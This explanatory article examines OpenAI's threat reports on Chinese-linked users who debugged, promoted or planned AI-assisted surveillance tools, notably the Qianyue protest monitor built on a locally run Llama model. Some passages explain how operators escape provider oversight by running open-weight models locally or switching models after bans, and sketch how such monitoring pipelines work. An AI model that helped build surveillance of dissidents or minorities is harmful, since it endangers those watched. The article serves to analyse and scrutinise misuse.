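# What OpenAI's threat reports revealed about Chinese-linked surveillance tools built on AI models

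## How OpenAI's threat reports are made, and what they had shown by the end of 2024

Since February 2024, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports with case studies of users it banned for misuse. Several describe users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for help with software for watching protesters, Uyghurs and critics of the Chinese government. How much these cases prove is disputed, because only OpenAI has seen the conversations, it could not confirm that anyone used the software, and it competes with the makers of other models mentioned in the cases.

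OpenAI's series of threat reports began with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). It was still running in October 2026, when *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered Russian and Iranian campaigns.

### What the maker of a model can see

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The models behind ChatGPT are closed, which means their parameters stay on OpenAI's servers. When a user types a prompt, it goes to OpenAI's computers, which work out an answer and send it back. OpenAI can therefore log what people ask, train the model to refuse certain requests, and ban accounts that break its rules.

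The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model file, as Meta has done with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and the Chinese company DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and run it on their own machines, which is called local deployment. The maker then sees no prompts and has no account to close. The model may still refuse some requests, since refusal is partly a product of training, but the user can retrain it or try a different one without anyone outside knowing. Makers of open-weight models can still see prompts sent through their own services. Someone who uses DeepSeek through the company's website sends every prompt to DeepSeek's servers, much as a ChatGPT user sends them to OpenAI's.

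OpenAI learns about locally deployed models more or less by accident, when somebody building a program around an open-weight model gets stuck and pastes the code into ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered Peer Review, the monitoring tool it reported in February 2025, this way. In The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025), Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, said that threat actors (people behind hostile activity) "sometimes give us a glimpse of what they are doing" elsewhere on the internet.

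### How a case study comes about

Many of OpenAI's investigations start with a lead from outside the company. *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), OpenAI's October report, gives the origin of all eleven of its cases. Seven began with an outside tip or with something that Microsoft, Meta, academics or the press had already published, and OpenAI found the other four through its own searches. Investigators then go through the suspect accounts' conversations, using OpenAI's models to translate, sort and summarize them.

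OpenAI infers where a user is from several signs, most of them weak. The operators of Peer Review prompted in Chinese and kept to mainland business hours, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). Another group posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but typed the Simplified characters used on the mainland, where a Hong Kong firm would normally use Traditional ones, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so a user there has to connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server in another country. Using a VPN is a poor clue by itself, since every harmless user in China needs one too. Language and working hours are not much more specific, because Singapore and Malaysia are in the same time zone as Beijing and many people there write Simplified Chinese.

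None of these signs identifies a user's employer, so investigators depend on what users type and upload to find it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one group that had uploaded a report on its own methods for swaying opinion and escaping detection by social media platforms. OpenAI said the group was likely at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. A second group in the same report used the vocabulary of Chinese police work when asking for risk assessments of protests and petitioning, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its users belonged to. Technical traces are better evidence when they exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into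 opening malware or giving up passwords.

Most of the write-ups use fixed headings, which OpenAI adapted from the "ABC" framework (actor, behavior, content) of Graphika, a firm that studies online networks. "Actor" covers who the users seem to be, and "behavior" covers how they operated. In October 2024 OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", the technical term for what a model returns to a prompt. A last heading, "impact", covers the results. For covert influence operations, campaigns that spread political content while hiding who is behind them, OpenAI scores impact on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution of how far a campaign's posts travel beyond its own accounts. The scale doesn't work for a monitoring tool, which doesn't depend on reaching an audience. OpenAI gave Peer Review no score and wrote that judging its impact would require information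 from others, including operators of open-source models.

The evidence in a threat report is usually strongest when it matches a banned account's private output to public posts. Investigators take text the account generated and search for the same words online. In one Russian case, OpenAI saw a user generate seven tweets from a single prompt and found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, with view counts from 57 to over 150,000. Anyone can look at such posts, and X can check who runs the accounts. When someone asks ChatGPT to fix code or polish a sales brochure, there are no comparable public posts to check.

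After banning accounts, OpenAI shares what it calls threat indicators, such as web domains, with other companies, which can sometimes confirm its findings. After OpenAI shared its findings on an Iranian operation in August 2024, Meta confirmed that an Instagram account in the network belonged to an Iranian campaign it already knew about. A ban may only interrupt an operation. In early June 2024, OpenAI cut off an operation it named A2Z, which mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. The operation's known social media accounts stopped posting for weeks, but some resumed in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated but did not come from OpenAI's models. A year later, OpenAI linked the same people to an operation that Anthropic had caught using Claude, which is also a closed model. Neither company could have logged their activity if they had switched to a model they ran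 locally.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI can see only its own users, so a developer who debugs a monitoring tool with Qwen or DeepSeek never appears in its threat reports. A careful police bureau presumably keeps its work off American servers altogether. The reports therefore cover people who preferred ChatGPT and took the risk, and nobody knows what share they are of everyone doing such work. OpenAI acknowledges much of this. In its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it called itself only one part of the world of AI and welcomed similar reports from Google and Anthropic. That October, it described its material on China as "a limited snapshot" that showed individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it.

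OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. It called those of October 2024 a "sample" and those on China a year later "a selection of our disruptions". Its running totals do not show how many cases it withheld. In October 2024, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations that year. The February, May and October reports contain 21 case studies between them, so the figure may count only published cases.

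OpenAI mostly summarizes the prompts, so readers rarely see them. This matters because many of the requests are ordinary. OpenAI described a "gray zone" of translating texts, modifying code or creating a website, where the same request could come from a criminal or a student. It explained that it judges by patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges. That seems the right approach, but outsiders cannot inspect those patterns.

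Much of what OpenAI knows about events outside ChatGPT comes from users' own words in sales pitches, status reports and performance reviews. People write those to impress a client or a boss, so they may exaggerate. OpenAI acknowledged that it "cannot independently verify" the descriptions of the Peer Review tool, and in a 2026 case about romance scams it named the scammers' own inputs as its primary source of evidence. OpenAI also has its own interest in the reports, since *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tied them to the company's policy aims.

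I don't think this means the cases are invented, but one episode shows how they can go wrong.

In October 2024 OpenAI rated a Russian operation, Stop News, at Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, largely because a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church seemed to have agreed to partnerships with its fake news sites. VIGINUM, a French government agency, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to plant the partnership notices on the school's and church's websites. OpenAI published the correction itself. Outsiders could find the mistake because the websites were public, but they have no similar public evidence to check in the surveillance cases.

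### Chinese-linked users in the reports of 2024

The short February 2024 report dealt with hackers and described no surveillance tools. Working with Microsoft, OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated groups, two of them Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon had researched companies and security tools, debugged code and written text probably meant for phishing. Salmon Typhoon had translated technical papers, looked up public information on intelligence agencies and asked about ways to hide a running process on a computer. OpenAI judged that its models gave such groups little that they couldn't get from existing tools.

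In May, OpenAI published *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), its first report on political manipulation. Goldstein and DiResta (2024), in *Propagandists are using AI too*, treated it as a corporate "first" because a company was disclosing that propagandists had misused its products. The report's Chinese case was Spamouflage, a network that researchers had followed since 2019 and that posts praise of China and attacks on China's critics across many platforms. The attribution had support from outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), Meta had linked the network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement", and the FBI had traced some of its social media activity to a unit of China's Ministry of Public Security.

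Spamouflage used ChatGPT mostly to write material for publication, including articles accusing Japan of polluting the sea with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. In April 2024 it generated both an English-language attack on the dissident Cai Xia and the replies to it, which the network's own accounts posted on X. OpenAI saw no real accounts join in. The campaign scored a 2 on the Breakout Scale, and the only visible views of some posts came from OpenAI's investigators.

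Some of its other requests come closer to surveillance. The operators asked for summaries of posts by critics of the Chinese government. OpenAI reported that they had its models summarize large numbers of social media posts, especially Chinese-language ones, and assess whether each was favorable or hostile. They also asked how to apply for developer accounts on social media, which typically let a program read posts in bulk. In 2023 they had used the models to debug the visual theme of a website, revealscum.com, that published personal information about critics in the Chinese diaspora under the label "traitors". OpenAI found that its models had not written the site's content. This activity was monitoring and, in the website's case, intimidation, but OpenAI described no tool built for the purpose. The users brought posts to ChatGPT, and the analysis ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company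 could see and stop it.

The Chinese case of October 2024 also involved hacking. A group that security firms call SweetSpecter had emailed OpenAI employees, posing as a ChatGPT user with a problem. The attachment would have installed malware that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's filters blocked the emails to corporate addresses, and an outside tip in May led investigators to ChatGPT accounts on the same infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the users had asked about known software vulnerabilities, code for sending text messages to chosen numbers, and themes that would interest government employees.

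The closest thing to a surveillance tool in OpenAI's 2024 reports came from an Iranian group, STORM-0817, which used ChatGPT to debug spyware for Android phones. The spyware could collect contacts, call logs, location, browsing history and files received through WhatsApp. The group also got help with a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages, to gather details of a given Instagram account's followers. OpenAI wrote that one of the people the group tried the scraper on appeared to be an Iranian journalist critical of the government.

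Nimmo told The New York Times in February 2025 that Peer Review was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind that OpenAI had uncovered. The 2024 reports support this if "AI-powered" means that the tool itself runs on an AI model. ChatGPT helped write the Iranian programs, but OpenAI did not mention any language model within them that read what they collected. Spamouflage used a model to read its critics' posts, but had no dedicated software built around it.

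## February 2025: a protest-monitoring tool that ran on Llama and was debugged with ChatGPT

On 21 February 2025, OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users were promoting and debugging a tool for monitoring social media. It named the cluster Peer Review because the users advertised surveillance software and reviewed it. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had closed or who employed the users. It thought the users typed their prompts by hand, judging by the number and variety of the prompts. It also thought several people may have shared one of the accounts.

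### What the users asked ChatGPT to do

Some requests were ordinary research of the kind people used to do with a search engine. The users asked for public information about American think tanks, and about politicians and officials in Australia, Cambodia and the United States.

They also asked ChatGPT to translate and analyze screenshots of English-language documents. Some were announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of China, and may have come from social media. Others seemed to concern diplomacy and government in the Indo-Pacific. OpenAI could not tell whether the documents were authentic or how the users had obtained them. Reading the protest announcements was the closest ChatGPT itself came to surveillance, since the users said they reported on protests to the Chinese state. News stories about Peer Review mostly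 left out the screenshots and concentrated on the code.

In a third group of requests, the users asked ChatGPT for short comments about American politics and about Chinese dissident organizations, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. They sometimes told it to write as an English speaker called "Thompson". This looks like preparation for a covert influence operation, but OpenAI could not find the comments online.

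The rest of the work was on the monitoring tool. The users had ChatGPT write and proofread promotional texts for it, and one account had ChatGPT fix and modify the tool's code.

### The Qianyue tool

The users called their product the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". It was a social media listening tool, software that collects posts from many platforms, sorts them by topic or author and reports on them to a client. Many companies use such tools to learn what customers think of them.

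According to the promotional texts, Qianyue took in posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. It looked for conversations about Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users claimed that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in Germany, Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

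The user of another banned account worked on the code. The model named most often in it was "llama3.1:8b", the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The code called it through Ollama, a free program for downloading and running open-weight models. OpenAI said Llama drove the tool's "analysis and generation", so it was presumably meant to read the posts and write the reports. The users had ChatGPT debug the program and polish the pitch. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on OpenAI's models.

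OpenAI did not publish the code, but a monitoring program built on Ollama usually fetches posts and sends each one to the model with a written instruction, for example to decide whether the post announces a protest and to note the place and date. The program stores the model's short answers and later combines them into a report. All of this can run on the developer's own machine.

### Why such a small model was enough

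Running a model locally requires enough memory to hold all its parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, which is called quantization. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes.

Suppliers give similar figures. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, lists a minimum of 16 gigabytes of graphics memory for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits and 8 gigabytes at 8 bits. It recommends about twice as much because the model also needs room for the text it is working on. Ollama's version is a 4.7-gigabyte download, or a little under 5 bits per parameter. A gaming computer or a good laptop can run it, and a single typed command downloads and starts it.

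The loss of quality can be small. Neural Magic's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024) gives an average benchmark score of 65.90 for an 8-bit version, against 66.47 for the original. Speed is not much of a problem either. Jetson AI Lab's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists about 112 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a 4-bit version handling eight requests at once on a Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer meant for robots and similar devices. That is about 9.7 million tokens a day. If a verdict on a post took 20 tokens, one such machine could in theory label more than 400,000 posts a day, though the time needed to read the posts would lower that number.

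An 8-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes than a large one, but spotting an announcement of a demonstration is fairly easy, and a human can check the results.

More ambitious surveillance needs far more hardware. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyzes leaked files from Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's intercepted traffic, movements and social ties into profiles that predict behavior. In 2024 they discussed "GPU limitations", a shortage of the specialized chips that run large models, and moved toward older methods. A tool like Qianyue would probably not have been held back by this shortage, because it only had to read public posts.

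### What OpenAI saw and what the press reported

OpenAI had the users' conversations, so it knew what they had asked for, what their code looked like and what they wrote about their product. Its information about the tool's clients and results came only from the users' promotional texts, which it could not verify. OpenAI also wrote that it could not see "whether, how or where" anyone had deployed the code. No outsider has shown that the tool ever monitored a protest, that an embassy received a report, or that anyone was harmed because of it.

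The user who debugged the code with ChatGPT also claimed, in what looked like an end-of-year performance review, to have generated phishing emails for unnamed clients in China. OpenAI found no evidence that AI had been used for that work, and no claim that it had.

Much of the coverage was less careful. The New York Times opened by reporting that OpenAI had found evidence that "a Chinese security operation had built" an AI-powered surveillance tool. OpenAI wrote only that the users likely originated in China, without tying them to any security agency, and that their code "appeared intended to implement" such a tool. Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* treated the tool's existence as settled and called it Peer Review, OpenAI's name for the accounts. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes the system as "deployed by Chinese state-linked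 actors", although it labels this as alleged.

Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code* stayed closer to the evidence, describing a program that the sales documents "suggest was designed to monitor" anti-Chinese sentiment. OpenAI later gave the case its own web page, *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), subtitled "AI-assisted surveillance planning", and "planning" seems about right for what OpenAI could prove.

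The sales pitches also suggest that the users worked for a contractor, since a security service would have little reason to write them. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) described a large and competitive Chinese market for monitoring public opinion. The market grew after a 2016 central government directive made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to trouble online. Police, courts, universities and hospitals buy these services. Even authorities in small cities with few links abroad increasingly want Western platforms monitored, partly because Chinese citizens and the diaspora use them.

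In such a market, a vendor gains from claiming that embassies and intelligence agents already use its product, whether or not they do. Qianyue may have been a working system with government clients, but the ChatGPT activity would have looked much the same if it were an unfinished prototype with exaggerated marketing.

### Would the tool have needed Llama?

*OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, included Meta's reply. Meta said that its model, if involved, was probably one of many available to the users, including models made in China. It added that China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in technology, and that Chinese firms were releasing open models as fast as American firms.

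Meta seems to be right that the users had alternatives. A later version of Ollama's list includes a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, which is also a 4.7-gigabyte download and starts with the same kind of command. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, perhaps too late for this code, but Alibaba had already published Qwen models of similar size. A developer can often switch models in a program that uses Ollama by changing the model's name and adjusting the instructions.

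The evidence that these users relied on Chinese models is weaker. The account that debugged the code also referred to Qwen and to an unspecified DeepSeek model. But OpenAI mentioned this in the same sentence as other code, apparently for analyzing malware, so the models may have been unrelated to Qianyue.

OpenAI gave the Chinese models little prominence. In the report's opening summary, it said that the users had used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and "another U.S. AI lab", but did not mention Qwen or DeepSeek in connection with the case. On a press call the day before publication, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo presented the case as an attempt to use "democratic or US-based AI for non-democratic purposes", though he added that this was according to material the users had generated themselves. The Star noted that OpenAI had spent recent months warning American politicians about the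 threat from Chinese-built AI. A case about the misuse of American models fitted that message better than one about a developer who tried models from both countries.

Leaked files from another company, GoLaxy, a Beijing firm founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggest that monitoring on this scale did not depend on models like Llama. Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University received the 399 pages of internal documents through a colleague's link in April 2025, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that a disgruntled employee appeared to have leaked them, and that most of the dated ones were from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

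One of the undated documents is the script of a presentation by GoLaxy's team to leaders of the Academy. It probably dates from 2020, because it describes Hong Kong's national security law as recent. The team said it was monitoring 9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 users in Hong Kong. It claimed to have identified among them more than 3,000 main participants in discussions of two political events, one of which was the new law, along with over 100 opinion leaders and more than 20 news outlets.

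Meta launched the first Llama in February 2023, according to Fortune (2026), more than two years after the monitoring that GoLaxy described. GoLaxy did use an older kind of AI to group posts into events and judge the stance of the people who wrote them. In a specification dated 6 March 2024, its planners wanted a page on each monitored person, with education, jobs, family, linked accounts and hours of activity online. They assigned separate algorithms to extracting social relationships, judging opinions and identifying topics.

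By then, open-weight language models were available, and one could have done much of this from written instructions. Llama may mainly have saved a developer like the one in the Peer Review case from having to build such algorithms. That lets a small team attempt what GoLaxy said it had more than 50 people working on.

GoLaxy's claims have some of the same weaknesses as Qianyue's, because the script was meant to impress potential supporters. The company also told The New York Times that the information presented to it was "misinformation" and that its products relied mainly on open-source data. But the files contain at least one finished monitoring report, and OpenAI described nothing comparable from Qianyue. The report covers Taiwan for the week ending 1 December 2023. It counts 94,791 posts from the island's media and social platforms, tracks how each party was doing before the presidential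 election and includes advice for "our side" on how to respond.

GoLaxy later added DeepSeek to its public platform, and Chinese police also turned to DeepSeek and Qwen. Developers of such tools clearly did not need Llama. Still, Meta's reply does not explain why Llama appeared more often than any other model in this developer's code when Chinese models were also available. The most likely reason is that it was free, convenient and good enough, which is also why Meta's other users chose it.

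### Meta's license and OpenAI's ban

Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* requires users to follow the law and the *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids collecting or inferring private information about people without the legal right to do so. It's unclear whether Qianyue broke this rule, since the tool was meant to read public posts, and doing so for the Chinese authorities may be legal in China. OpenAI's policy more directly prohibits the unauthorized monitoring of individuals, including for governments that seek to suppress rights.

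The bigger difference is in enforcement. Meta can terminate the license of someone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to learn of the breach and identify who was responsible, and it cannot remove a copy from someone else's computer.

Meta had faced this problem a few months earlier, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Fortune (2024) found it unclear whether anyone was using the tool. Meta called military use of this kind "unauthorized" and made the same points about Chinese investment and open models, but Gizmodo observed that the company had no recourse once it had released the model.

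OpenAI was able to enforce its policy by banning the users' accounts. They could no longer use ChatGPT to debug code, translate and write copy, though they could open new accounts or switch to another model. The ban did not affect the tool itself, because the users kept whatever code ChatGPT had already repaired, and any copy of Llama on their machines would have kept working.

OpenAI asked operators of open-source models to help judge the impact. If the tool ran locally, its users were themselves the operators, so the appeal would not have helped. Meta was better placed to help because it owned Facebook and Instagram, two of the platforms from which Qianyue was supposed to collect posts, and could look there for accounts or programs gathering them in bulk.

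## June 2025 to late 2026: surveillance proposals and police use of locally run models

OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, its first after Peer Review, covered ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin. Some of the Chinese users were gathering data about people, and others were learning to run open-weight models themselves, but none of the cases centered on a monitoring tool.

### June 2025: profiles from X and Bluesky

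A group that OpenAI named Uncle Spam mostly wrote posts for fake American accounts, taking both sides of arguments over issues such as tariffs. According to OpenAI, the same users repeatedly asked ChatGPT for code to extract profiles, follower lists and other personal details from X and Bluesky, a smaller, similar network. The requests involved ordinary tools, including Tweepy, a free code library for reading X, and Bluesky's public programming interface. The users also got guidance from ChatGPT on analyzing profiles for people's personal characteristics and the organizations they belonged to.

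OpenAI thought the users might have wanted to sort people into categories or work out their connections. It didn't say whose profiles the users wanted, whether ChatGPT wrote the extraction code, or whether anyone ran it. An influence operation could use such data to choose its targets, but marketing firms make the same requests.

Another group, VAGue Focus, posed as European journalists and a Turkish consultancy to get information out of Westerners. Its users claimed, in what looked like marketing material, to find influential people on social media with machine learning and automated scraping. OpenAI could not verify this, and the activity it found was "strikingly small", consisting of nine X accounts and one website.

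Users' accounts of their own work are not always inflated, though. In a third Chinese case, Sneer Review, the users had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had set up and run a network of fake accounts. The network's online behavior closely matched that description. The performance review was for internal use, while VAGue Focus seems to have been addressing customers, which may explain the difference.

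In the fourth case, OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two hacking groups that others had publicly attributed to China. While getting help with servers and software, these users also worked on local deployments of language models such as DeepSeek. They were apparently using ChatGPT to set up a model whose use OpenAI would not be able to see. One user researched how to have ChatGPT or DeepSeek run a penetration test, in which the model would read a scan of a network, propose a command, receive the result and propose the next one. OpenAI did not report what the local models were for, and nothing in the case connects them to surveillance.

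### October 2025: a "probe" and a warning system for Uyghur travelers

The October 2025 report had a section on surveillance by users apparently linked to the Chinese government. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), the web version of that section, summarizes part of the activity as "surveillance-related planning". The users asked ChatGPT for help with proposals and publicity, but did not ask it to do the monitoring.

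One user was working on a social media listening tool, supposedly for a government client, and asked for promotional materials and project plans. The user called it a "probe" that could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The Peer Review users listed the same platforms for their own product, except with Telegram instead of TikTok. OpenAI did not name any AI model inside the probe and could not verify that any government body had used it. It said only that the user was "possibly" connecting from China through a VPN.

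Another user, who OpenAI believed was likely connected to a government entity, wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn early when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were traveling. The user did not define that category. The word "inflow" suggests that the system was meant for an office that wanted to know who was about to arrive in its area.

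The proposed system may not have needed a language model. Passengers in China generally give an identity number when they buy train or plane tickets, so a program could match bookings against a police list with an ordinary database search. The "model" in the title could mean a set of rules for flagging records. The user asked only for a general proposal, not code. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the system would use or whether anyone had built it.

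OpenAI did not report what ChatGPT returned in either case, and it mentioned no refusal. The omission matters because a polished proposal for tracking an ethnic minority would be worse than a refusal or a few vague paragraphs.

It gave more detail about users who wanted information on particular people. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, without the funding sources or the organizers' names, probably mainly because it lacked access to them rather than because of a safeguard. A local model connected to a police force's own records would not have the same limit. A third user wanted a daily summary of news relevant to China, including sensitive subjects such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. A search engine could also have supplied this news.

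The report's phishing case also touched on profiling. The hackers' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. They had ChatGPT write emails and repair code, and they researched how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. They seem to have been considering a program that would read web pages, list people to email and generate something likely to interest each of them. OpenAI could not tell whether they built it or which model they chose. It classified the idea as using an "external LLM API", a connection to a language model run elsewhere, so they probably did not plan to run the model locally.

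CNN asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about the findings. Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, replied, "We oppose groundless attacks and slanders against China" (Lyngaas and Sciutto, *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*). Liu also described China's laws and ethical guidelines for AI. The statement CNN published did not address the probe or the Uyghur proposal. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told CNN that the Communist Party had long been watching its population and now hoped AI would make it "a little bit better" at this.

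In October 2025, OpenAI had attributed the requests to individuals, not institutions. It was less careful in its June 2026 report, which said that "Chinese government entities" had requested the Uyghur proposal, although the original case involved one user with a likely connection to one entity.

### February 2026: status reports on "cyber special operations"

The report of 25 February 2026 had stronger evidence of police involvement. OpenAI had banned an account linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", though it did not explain how it made the link. The user regularly had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called cyber special operations, which were covert campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad.

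Most of the material concerned harassment and propaganda, but the operations also involved surveillance. According to OpenAI, they included analyzing and profiling targets. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. The police must have thought they could connect an account on a foreign platform to her, but OpenAI did not report how they had done so.

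In one report the user claimed that 300 operators in their province were running influence operations on Chinese and foreign platforms. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere, so OpenAI inferred that there were at least hundreds of staff nationwide. The user also mentioned AI systems for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. Most of these appeared to be open-weight models that the teams ran locally.

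A monthly report named three models that teams in the province had supposedly tried:

- DeepSeek-R1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.
- Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba.
- YOLOv8, which is not a language model. It finds and labels objects, such as people and vehicles, in images and video. It is also not Chinese.

OpenAI did not say what each model was used for. A language model could summarize a critic's posts or draft a profile, and an object detector could sort large numbers of photographs. The hardware is also uncertain. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a powerful server, while its smallest versions run on a laptop, and Qwen2.5 also comes in a range of sizes. The user claimed only that teams had "experimented" with the models, which could mean anything from a brief test to daily use.

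OpenAI could not confirm even the experiments, but in June 2026 it wrote that China's strategy of cyber special operations "emphasizes" locally deployed Chinese models. The only basis it has disclosed for this claim is still one person's status reports.

OpenAI searched the internet for the campaigns the user described and found traces of several, which makes those reports more credible. The user mentioned a website that exposed personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words were on the logo of revealscum.com, the site that Spamouflage's operators had worked on in 2023. The user also claimed that operators had spread fake obituaries and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in October 2023.

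The user also recorded failures. By the user's own count, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of these, or 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. Such poor results suggest that the user was not inventing them to please a superior.

All of this supports the user's account of harassment, which leaves public traces. Outsiders can't check the claims about the 300 operators, the profiling or the local models in the same way. Chinese police were probably trying DeepSeek and Qwen, since both were free and could run locally, but how much they relied on them is unknown. It is also odd that an official took internal paperwork to an American company when colleagues supposedly had local models for it. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote better, or this user had no access to the local systems.

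The same report described another group, Silver Lining Playbook, which used a fake Hong Kong consultancy to approach American officials and policy analysts. Its users asked ChatGPT about the locations of federal offices, the distribution of federal staff by state, and Voice of America hosts, including their past interviews and interests. They also uploaded screenshots of one American's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could tailor an email to that person. ChatGPT answered the factual questions from public sources and drafted emails, but OpenAI could not determine whether the group sent any.

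### The plan that ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, the user behind the status reports asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. Takaichi had criticized the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user already had a six-part outline that included negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, accusations of far-right leanings, and anger over the cost of living and American tariffs. The last part was praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia.

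ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed the earlier outline but left out the part about Inner Mongolia. OpenAI did not mention a refusal this time.

In the status report, the operators claimed to have launched a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes on the plan's themes. The hashtag was so rare that coincidence is unlikely. None of the posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, although a Pixiv user had labeled four of five cartoons as AI-generated. OpenAI did not identify the model that made them.

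The refusal kept ChatGPT from improving the plan, but the operators could already write one, and they were publishing within about two weeks. The refusal may have made their posts less polished. The first hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and a more natural version appeared in November, apparently from the same people. But better wording would hardly have made the campaign succeed, since the YouTube videos OpenAI found had at most four views each and most of the posts on X had no engagement. The social media platforms probably did more damage than the refusal, since the user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

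Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) mentions only the refusal in its headline, but ChatGPT did edit reports on such operations. A model can more easily detect harm in a request to smear a politician than in a request to edit a document about something that has already happened. The user also kept access to ChatGPT after the refusal. If OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, it might never have learned that the campaign went ahead.

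### June 2026: a system for watching "key persons"

The June 2026 report covered two groups that wrote propaganda about American technology policy. One of them, which OpenAI named Tech and Tariffs, also asked ChatGPT to propose an AI system for monitoring public opinion online. According to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the system would scrape "harmful" information posted by "key persons", keep logs, download videos for content analysis, and send risk alerts. Chinese police use the term "key persons" for people they keep under special watch, including petitioners and dissidents.

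ChatGPT produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. This is the most detailed account OpenAI has given of its model's response to a request for a surveillance system. Collection is the part most specific to surveillance, but leaving it out would have made little difference to a competent developer, because collecting public posts is a common programming task with many published guides, as the tools in the Uncle Spam case show.

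OpenAI did not say that anyone had built the system. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reported that the company could not directly attribute the group.

The other group, Data Center Bandwagon, asked for public information about Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, whose X account was also a target in the February case. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li. The group also used ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and format data for spreadsheets, and asked for code to automate logins on several platforms.

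OpenAI found it ironic that both groups had used American AI to attack American AI, and wrote that it could not determine why they had done so. The groups may have wanted more natural English, since one was posing as ordinary Americans.

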